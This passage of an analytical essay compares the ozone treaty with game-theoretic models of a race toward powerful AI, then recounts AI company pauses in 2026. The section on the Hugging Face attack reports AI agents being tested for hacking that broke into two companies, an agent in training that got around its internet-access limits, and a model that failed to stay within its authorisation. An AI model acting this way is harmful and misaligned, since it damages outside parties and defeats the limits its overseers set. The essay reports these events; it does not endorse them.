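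These figures are a better measure of the danger than of the treaty's effect, because they come from a simulation in which governments do nothing for decades as the damage grows. That is hard to believe, since the United States had good reason to cut its own use even without a treaty. A fair comparison would be with a world where only some countries imposed bans, and did so late. Nobody can say how much ozone that world would have lost, but it would have lost less than the simulated one.

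The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

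The ozone layer may recover later than those dates. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the share escaping is higher. Together with debris from spacecraft, these leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

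### The CFC-11 episode

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks it, so scientists expected emissions to keep falling for decades after production stopped. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

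Their instruments pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country. Matthew Rigby and colleagues did so using readings from two other stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers combined these readings with weather records to work out which pattern of emissions would produce the spikes. In 2019 they reported that eastern China's annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

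In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had earlier agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, but this had not removed every manufacturer's incentive to cheat.

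China stepped up inspections and penalties, and emissions soon fell. By 2019, emissions from eastern China were back to about their level before the rise, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year. The researchers thought the fall had probably come soon enough to avoid substantially delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

The episode gives qualified support to the view that the treaty can correct violations. Other countries never had to impose trade penalties, so the episode did not test whether they would have punished a government that refused to act. The offenders appear to have been private companies, which Beijing could pursue without giving up any of its own policies. The violation also lasted roughly six years before scientists exposed it. Finding the source then depended on two stations downwind, and nobody has traced the whole increase.

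### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics reply that protecting the ozone layer was easy because CFCs had cheap substitutes. The American estimates support this view. A cost of $21 billion was small for a large economy, and chemical companies such as DuPont could hope to sell the replacements. Continuing to use CFCs would also not have given any country a military advantage over its rivals.

In 1987, manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, but they still lacked proven substitutes for many refrigerators and for cleaning electronics. Chemical companies had cut back their research in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. The treaty gave them a reason to resume it by assuring them of a growing market for whatever they developed. Low costs helped states reach the agreement, which in turn helped lower costs further. Even cheap substitutes did not remove the temptation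 to let others do the work, as India's early resistance and the Chinese foam makers showed.

Greenhouse gases are a harder case. Carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel throughout the economy, and Sunstein reports an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, would have cost the United States $325 billion for benefits of only $12 billion. Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein downplayed other differences between ozone depletion and climate change and trusted cost-benefit analysis too much. Copying Montreal's trade limits would also be difficult, because making almost any product uses energy. Barrett doubted that countries would see such broad restrictions as credible or legitimate, and suggested separate agreements for different gases and industries. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 took this approach by adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate,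 to the Montreal Protocol. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The broader Paris Agreement has no trade limits, and the United States left it in January 2026.

### The five measures

Every country eventually had to give up CFCs, but they did not all have to start at the same time. Industrial countries used most of the world's supply in 1987, so a small group could greatly reduce global use and draw in the rest. A manufacturer that cheated could make foam somewhat more cheaply, but this gave no country a lead that others would have to match.

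Cheating can be detected because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere. A single air-sampling station can help to reveal that world emissions are too high, whereas satellites had to photograph missile silos one by one. Locating the source of the emissions requires nearby stations, and much of the world has none. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At the same meeting they discussed an unexplained gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount scientists find in the air.

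Governments also had time to react. The damage built up over decades, and six years of illegal production did not ruin the recovery. Few of the other cases allow such a slow response.

Compensation was the treaty's greatest advantage over the 1946 plan. China and India wanted help paying for new technology, and richer countries could provide it. The treaty's compensation fund still operates, but with less money. Its members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous three-year total as a record $965 million.

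## Models of a race in which disaster strikes everyone

A country that kept making CFCs gained no lead over the others, but a race for very capable AI could offer a valuable lead while risking a disaster that harms every party, whoever causes it. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races and disagree about whether the danger makes anyone hold back. Much of the disagreement comes from easily missed assumptions, and the table from the first section can show the most important one.

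### Adding disaster to the table

In that table, A and B each got 3 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and the other got 1. Suppose racing can also cause a disaster that leaves both with 0. Let p be the chance of disaster if one side races, and q the chance if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − p, 4(1 − p) |
| **A races** | 4(1 − p), 1 − p | 2(1 − q), 2(1 − q) |

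If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4(1 − p) by racing, so holding back is better once p exceeds 25%. If B races, A gets 1 − p by holding back and 2(1 − q) by racing. Depending on p and q, the same table can produce four different games.

| p | q | If B holds back, A gets | If B races, A gets | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3 by holding back, 3.6 by racing | 0.9 by holding back, 1.8 by racing | Prisoner's dilemma |
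| 30% | 30% | 3 or 2.8 | 0.7 or 1.4 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 70% | 3 or 3.6 | 0.9 or 0.6 | Chicken |
| 30% | 70% | 3 or 2.8 | 0.7 or 0.6 | Holding back is always best |

If the chance of disaster is 30% when one side races (p) and 70% when both do (q), A should hold back whatever B does, so it needs neither to trust B nor to inspect it. If q is also only 30%, A should race if B does, because holding back would not reduce the danger. A's expected payoff is then 1 − p from holding back and 2(1 − p) from racing, so racing is twice as good unless disaster is certain.

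Several writers argued in 2026 that the AI race is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made a formal version of the case. The basic argument needs only one formula. Racing alone stops being attractive once the chance of disaster exceeds

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from disaster).

In the table, winning is worth 1 more than mutual restraint and disaster is worth 3 less, so the threshold probability of disaster is 25%. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A leader who takes the risk of extinction seriously can therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning without believing that disaster is likely.

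This is a good reply to people who think restraint is irrational unless doom is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that restraint will happen. With both risks at 30%, A should hold back only if it is at least 78% confident that B will. Each side also acts on the risk it believes in. If A's engineers persuade it that p is 10%, A has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, even if B still puts the risk at 30%. Safety research could have the same effect by cutting the true risk from 30% to 10%, which would make racing alone attractive again.

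### How much safety a leader can afford

Developers can also choose how careful to be, which a choice between racing and holding back leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that each trade safety for speed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model in terms of three quantities:

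- Capability is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- The safety level, s, runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad a team finds a rival's victory compared with disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds losing as bad as disaster.

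A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. Disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − 0.2. A winner's payoff is its chance of avoiding disaster, so the runner-up would get just under s − 0.2 by winning and (1 − e)s by losing. It therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − 0.2, that is, as long as s is at most 0.2/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety level to the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by e.

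With a lead of 0.2, this gives a safety level of 0.2 when e is 1 and 0.5 when e is 0.4. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 when e is 0.4, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would get by losing. The leader has to cut safety to stay ahead, even though nobody overtakes it.

Adding teams increases the danger by shrinking the leader's average lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the gap between the top two averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

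| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Chance of disaster, e = 0.4 | 35% | 60% |

According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and greater enmity between them are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. The model's percentages mean little, because it assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

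More surprisingly, information about capabilities can raise the chance of disaster. Take two teams with e at 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and suppose neither knows any capability, even its own. Each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. It gains 0.01 × s by winning more often and loses 0.01 × 0.5 by winning less safely. These balance when s is 0.5, so both teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The information makes the leader safer when its lead is above 0.5, but in three races out of four the lead is smaller, and the leader takes more risk than it would have without the information.

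### A race in which each side can respond

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do it. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between those two. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

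Pacing means slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. In this model, two firms that are level with each other pace by both advancing at speed g, which keeps them exactly on the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.3, and the firms discount the future at r = 0.3 a year. Suppose also that a firm that paces builds capability at a fraction g = 0.5 of the racing speed. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1 a year, and a stream of profit that starts at 1 is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5. If both race, profits grow by 0.2 a year, but the firms face a constant hazard h of disaster, so the stream is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + h). The two streams are worth the same when h is 0.1 a year, which is about a 10% chance of disaster in the first year and 63%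 over ten years. In general, the firms do better if both pace than if both race when h is above (1 − g)(a − b).

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could choose together. An equilibrium instead requires that neither firm gain by changing only its own plan. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are two cutoffs, which under a constant hazard are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, or 0.1 and 0.25 with the numbers above.

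| Hazard above the safety threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 a year | Racing, and no lasting pacing |
| Between 0.1 and 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, and no longer racing whatever happens |

The lower cutoff matches the firms' joint preference because either firm can secure the racing payoff alone. A firm that races from a tie faces the same danger as in a joint race, and a slower rival only adds to its profits. The upper cutoff is the hazard above which racing stops being the best reply to a rival that always races. A leader could instead stay on the threshold for a while, which is safe but lets the follower catch up. This is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 0.25.

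In the middle region, the firms are in a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.2, pacing is worth 5 to each firm and racing only 3.3, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Below 0.1, both firms prefer racing, a situation Oye called Deadlock. The public might still prefer pacing, since each firm in the model counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

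Pacing is also not always the firms' best option. For part of the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by staying on the threshold. Two firms can therefore benefit from cooperating while still exposing everyone else to danger.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because firms that pace give up less growth. But safety progress is fixed in the model, so neither firm can speed it up.

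Firms that start above the threshold have less reason to pause, because their capabilities remain dangerous during the pause while their profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms above the threshold prefer waiting to racing only if safety research will catch up within about 1.6 years. If it will take longer, they continue racing, though they would have kept pace with safety research had they started at the threshold. This is one way restraint can get harder over time, since firms that outrun safety research for long enough lose their own reason to stop.

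### Hidden progress

As in the repeated game of the first section, the threat of a renewed race can keep firms pacing themselves. This works best when firms can see each other's progress immediately, but companies often keep their unreleased models secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also studied a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before it releases the result.

A firm that cheats can now race while its rival paces, until the rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheating firm never loses its lead. With the same numbers as before, the model's formula gives the longest delay in detection at which pacing can last.

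| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay before a firm sees its rival's progress |
|---|---|
| 0.12 a year | About 8 months |
| 0.15 a year | About 22 months |
| 0.20 a year | About 4.6 years |

Whether pacing can last depends on the delay only when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25. At lower hazards it can't last, and at higher ones it can. These figures depend on invented inputs, so they are not estimates for real companies, but the pattern shows that secrecy matters most when the danger is only slightly greater than the firms would tolerate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

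### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing its moves

Information raises the risk in Armstrong's 2013 model but supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model. The results are compatible because the teams and firms learn different things at different times. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. A team that finds itself in a close race has a reason to cut safety, and its rivals cannot respond afterward. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond, so a firm that speeds up loses the benefits of its rival's restraint.

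In practice, an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has paused may also discover how close it was to finishing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes how this could turn monitoring from helpful to dangerous. While inspectors report that a rival is years from deploying its system, the leader can take its time. But when they report that one side is nearly ready, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good.

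Monitoring is safer if it shows whether a party is keeping the agreement without revealing its exact position in the race, and if it starts while everyone is still far from the end of the race. The uranium survey proposed in 1946 would have failed the first condition, because it would have revealed where the Soviet mines were.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

Tan reaches the bleakest conclusion of these models, that a bigger shared disaster deters nobody. Two states compete to deploy an AI first. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize for deploying a safe system is 5, deployment costs 1, and a disaster would cost each state 20. The state that deploys can expect

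0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.

A state that waits while its rival deploys gets none of the prize but shares the disaster, so its expected payoff is −0.2 × 20, or −4. Deploying has an expected payoff of −1, which is a loss but 3 better than waiting. If a disaster costs 100 instead of 20, the expected payoffs become −17 for deploying and −20 for waiting. The difference is still 3 because the expected cost of disaster is the same for both choices.

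Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 6.25 when a disaster causes a loss of 20, and from 1.25 to 26.25 when the loss is 100. A worse disaster widens the range because it lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making following more attractive by comparison.

Overconfidence strengthens the effect. If a state thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose 6 by waiting, and deploying first becomes 5 better than waiting. The cost of disaster no longer cancels out and instead adds to the incentive to deploy first, so the people most afraid of a disaster may race hardest if they also trust themselves most.

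The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, which would be worth 0 to both, better than −1. Tan omits it on purpose, because he models a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with work by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, who found that cooperation can be stable when the players choose before the race begins. His result is convincing for a state that is sure its rival will deploy regardless. It gives much less support to his claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because the model doesn't include a mutual pause.

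Roussel and colleagues restore the possibility of a mutual pause. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 15% if it raced, and never if it paused. Their appendix gives the point at which pausing becomes a state's best choice. The figures below are for two equally capable states, with the harm from a disaster given as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

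| | Cost at which to pause if the rival pauses | Cost at which to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads usually decide the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about who will win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, small leads usually decide | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all race where a small lead usually decides the winner, both states race if the disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a stag hunt, in which each should pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other doesn't.

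When one state is more capable than the other, the two have different thresholds for pausing. With a lead of 0.2 and small leads usually decisive, the leading state should pause whatever the other does once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state should join the pause only when the harm exceeds about 3.6. Between those figures, the leading state pauses and the trailing state uses the time to catch up.

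In Roussel and colleagues' model, unlike in Tan's, the cost of disaster influences a state even when its rival is racing. A state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely, so its restraint reduces the danger. In Tan's model, a state that waits has no effect on the system its rival deploys. The same difference appeared in the opening table, where holding back against a racing rival made sense only if a second racer would have added to the risk.

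Which assumption fits better depends on how close the states are to deployment. Roussel and colleagues better describe a state with years of work ahead of it, which can still affect how carefully both sides build, while a state that expects its rival to deploy next week is closer to the position Tan describes. If this is right, an agreement reached early has a better chance, as Bohr thought about the atomic bomb.

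Roussel and colleagues suggest that a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. These show growing concern, but they don't show how much governments would give up to avoid a disaster, which the model requires. The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two players.

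### Sharing the prize

In the models that vary the gap between winning and losing, a smaller gap reduces the danger. The 2013 model represents this gap as enmity, and the later ones represent it as the loser's share of the prize. Compensation, the last of the five measures, is therefore unusually important in a race.

Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If two teams have an enmity of 1, pledge half the prize, and value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep, losing is less painful and they race as if enmity were 0.625. A leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. On average, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, despite the donations.

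The clause could be written to take effect only if every company signed, so that none would risk being the only one to give up money. Enforcing it afterwards would be harder, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

In Tan's model, with the numbers used earlier, the states would wait as long as a planner acting for both only if the loser received about 44% of the prize. Tan also considers requiring a state to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that one state would suffer in a global catastrophe, and he accepts that nobody could pay that much.

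Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the effect of a commercial prize for arriving first. In the model, three companies develop frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given date, and move from a system that automates software engineering for AI to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Besides hoping to win the prize, each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds.

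| | Length of the transition | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| The best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The best common rule would nearly halt research on more capable systems, cutting its share of the companies' computing power from 50% to 0.06%. If one company adopted the rule alone, its rivals would cut their share only to 35%, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 57%. The risk would also rise with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five, because each new company is another rival to beat and leaves the others taking a smaller share of the danger into account.

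These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the importance of arriving first until the simulated companies raced at that speed, so the model can't show that real companies race because of the prize. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule cuts it to about 4%. The contest for the prize then explains 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main case.

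The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge, which grows over time in the model. Without that learning, a slower transition would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the companies down.

Gan finds one way for companies to move at the pace the common rule would set, without imposing the rule. If every company published each advance immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. This goes further than letting rivals see who is ahead, because it gives them the advances too. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

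## The race between AI companies

The models lead to different conclusions about whether a company should slow down while its rivals press ahead. Frontier AI companies have faced this choice since 2023. Several have paused some of their work, but none has done so under an agreement with the others.

### The 2023 letter and a dropped promise

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of scientists and technology leaders called for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI. They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", a phrase Goldstein quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a rival developer, xAI, that July.

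Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a halt would have achieved little at the time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more dangerous ones. The argument is plausible, though it also suited Anthropic, a young company that was trying to catch up with OpenAI. In 2025 more than 50,000 people, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, signed another open letter, this time against building superintelligence, but the companies carried on.

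The AI companies preferred to write their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar documents. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability. It also used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what rivals were doing.

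Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, citing competition. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the logic of the 2013 model of a race, but that model predicts the most danger when the race is close, which is when the new promise doesn't apply. In Anthropic's defence, a company that stops alone in a close race may give the lead to a less careful one.

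Anthropic acted more cautiously than its written policy suggested. From February to June 2026, just after weakening its promise, it held back Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scathing about the company. But holding back a release is easier than stopping research, since the company can still use the model itself.

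### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

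Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, added that it was also slowing releases. In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped much more than it had in August, according to the Press Trust of India. That month OpenAI also shelved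 GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

The main pauses of 2026 were:

| Month | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
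| August | OpenAI | Training that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
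| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

The details for August come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Every company in the table acted for its own reasons, without requiring a rival to stop too. This makes sense if the danger comes from the company's own systems. When OpenAI's agents attack outsiders, OpenAI can end the attacks by stopping the agents, and it avoids lawsuits and lost customers even if Google and Anthropic carry on.

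The other danger Amodei describes is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can understand or control them. A pause by one company does much less to prevent this, because any rival could still cause the disaster. For this danger, the companies have mostly offered to slow down if others do. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Tech Trenches called its offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. No conditional pause has happened so far.

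### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first and soon passed 1,300. Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

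The employees asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. IFP, an American think tank, breaks the case into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace is a good response. Someone could accept the third claim while doubting the first, since having the option is far less of a burden than using it.

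The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it could be a stag hunt, depending on whether a company would still race if it knew the others had stopped. Altman said pacing was "in everyone's interest", which sounds like a stag hunt, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same.

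The industry was also divided about openness. Days earlier, some of the same companies had backed a letter in favour of models that anyone can download and modify. The programmer Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign the letter. Developers cannot take back such models once they have published them, even under a pacing agreement.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed building AI more slowly without halting it. He thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to study and correct them. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

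- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its employees have. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

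Anthropic committed only to evaluators. Altman matched that step and agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies, and would make it harder for companies to see one another's progress.

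Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Everyone could agree on the slogan because it didn't specify how much each would have to give up.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed more openly. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving each company to fix its own models, but it does not address the danger that one careless company could create for all of them.

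President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto compared the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman over the atomic bomb.

### October to December 2026

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If rivals have similar help, a company that delays for a week now falls about twice as far behind them as it would if they had none.

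AI companies may give outside evaluators less access than they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but thinks the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Concern over trade secrets also weakened proposals for inspecting biotechnology plants. An evaluator who can't see everything may still catch careless mistakes, but is less likely to catch a company that is hiding something.

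On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for setting limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a more capable model. On OpenAI's scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company began solving open mathematics problems with a model at about 0.76 and expects further large gains between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki wanted developers to promise not to cross certain limits until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed.

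Perplexity is harder to check than a count of missile silos. OpenAI calculates its figures from its private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and Pachocki acknowledged that developers test on different data. A model can also become more capable by reasoning step by step, without any change in its perplexity. Publishing the figures still put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because it gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

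Amodei and OpenAI published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law and said that, in the meantime, Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

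Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. These releases show that two rivals' pauses had not stopped Google from launching products, though they don't show how fast it was training new models.

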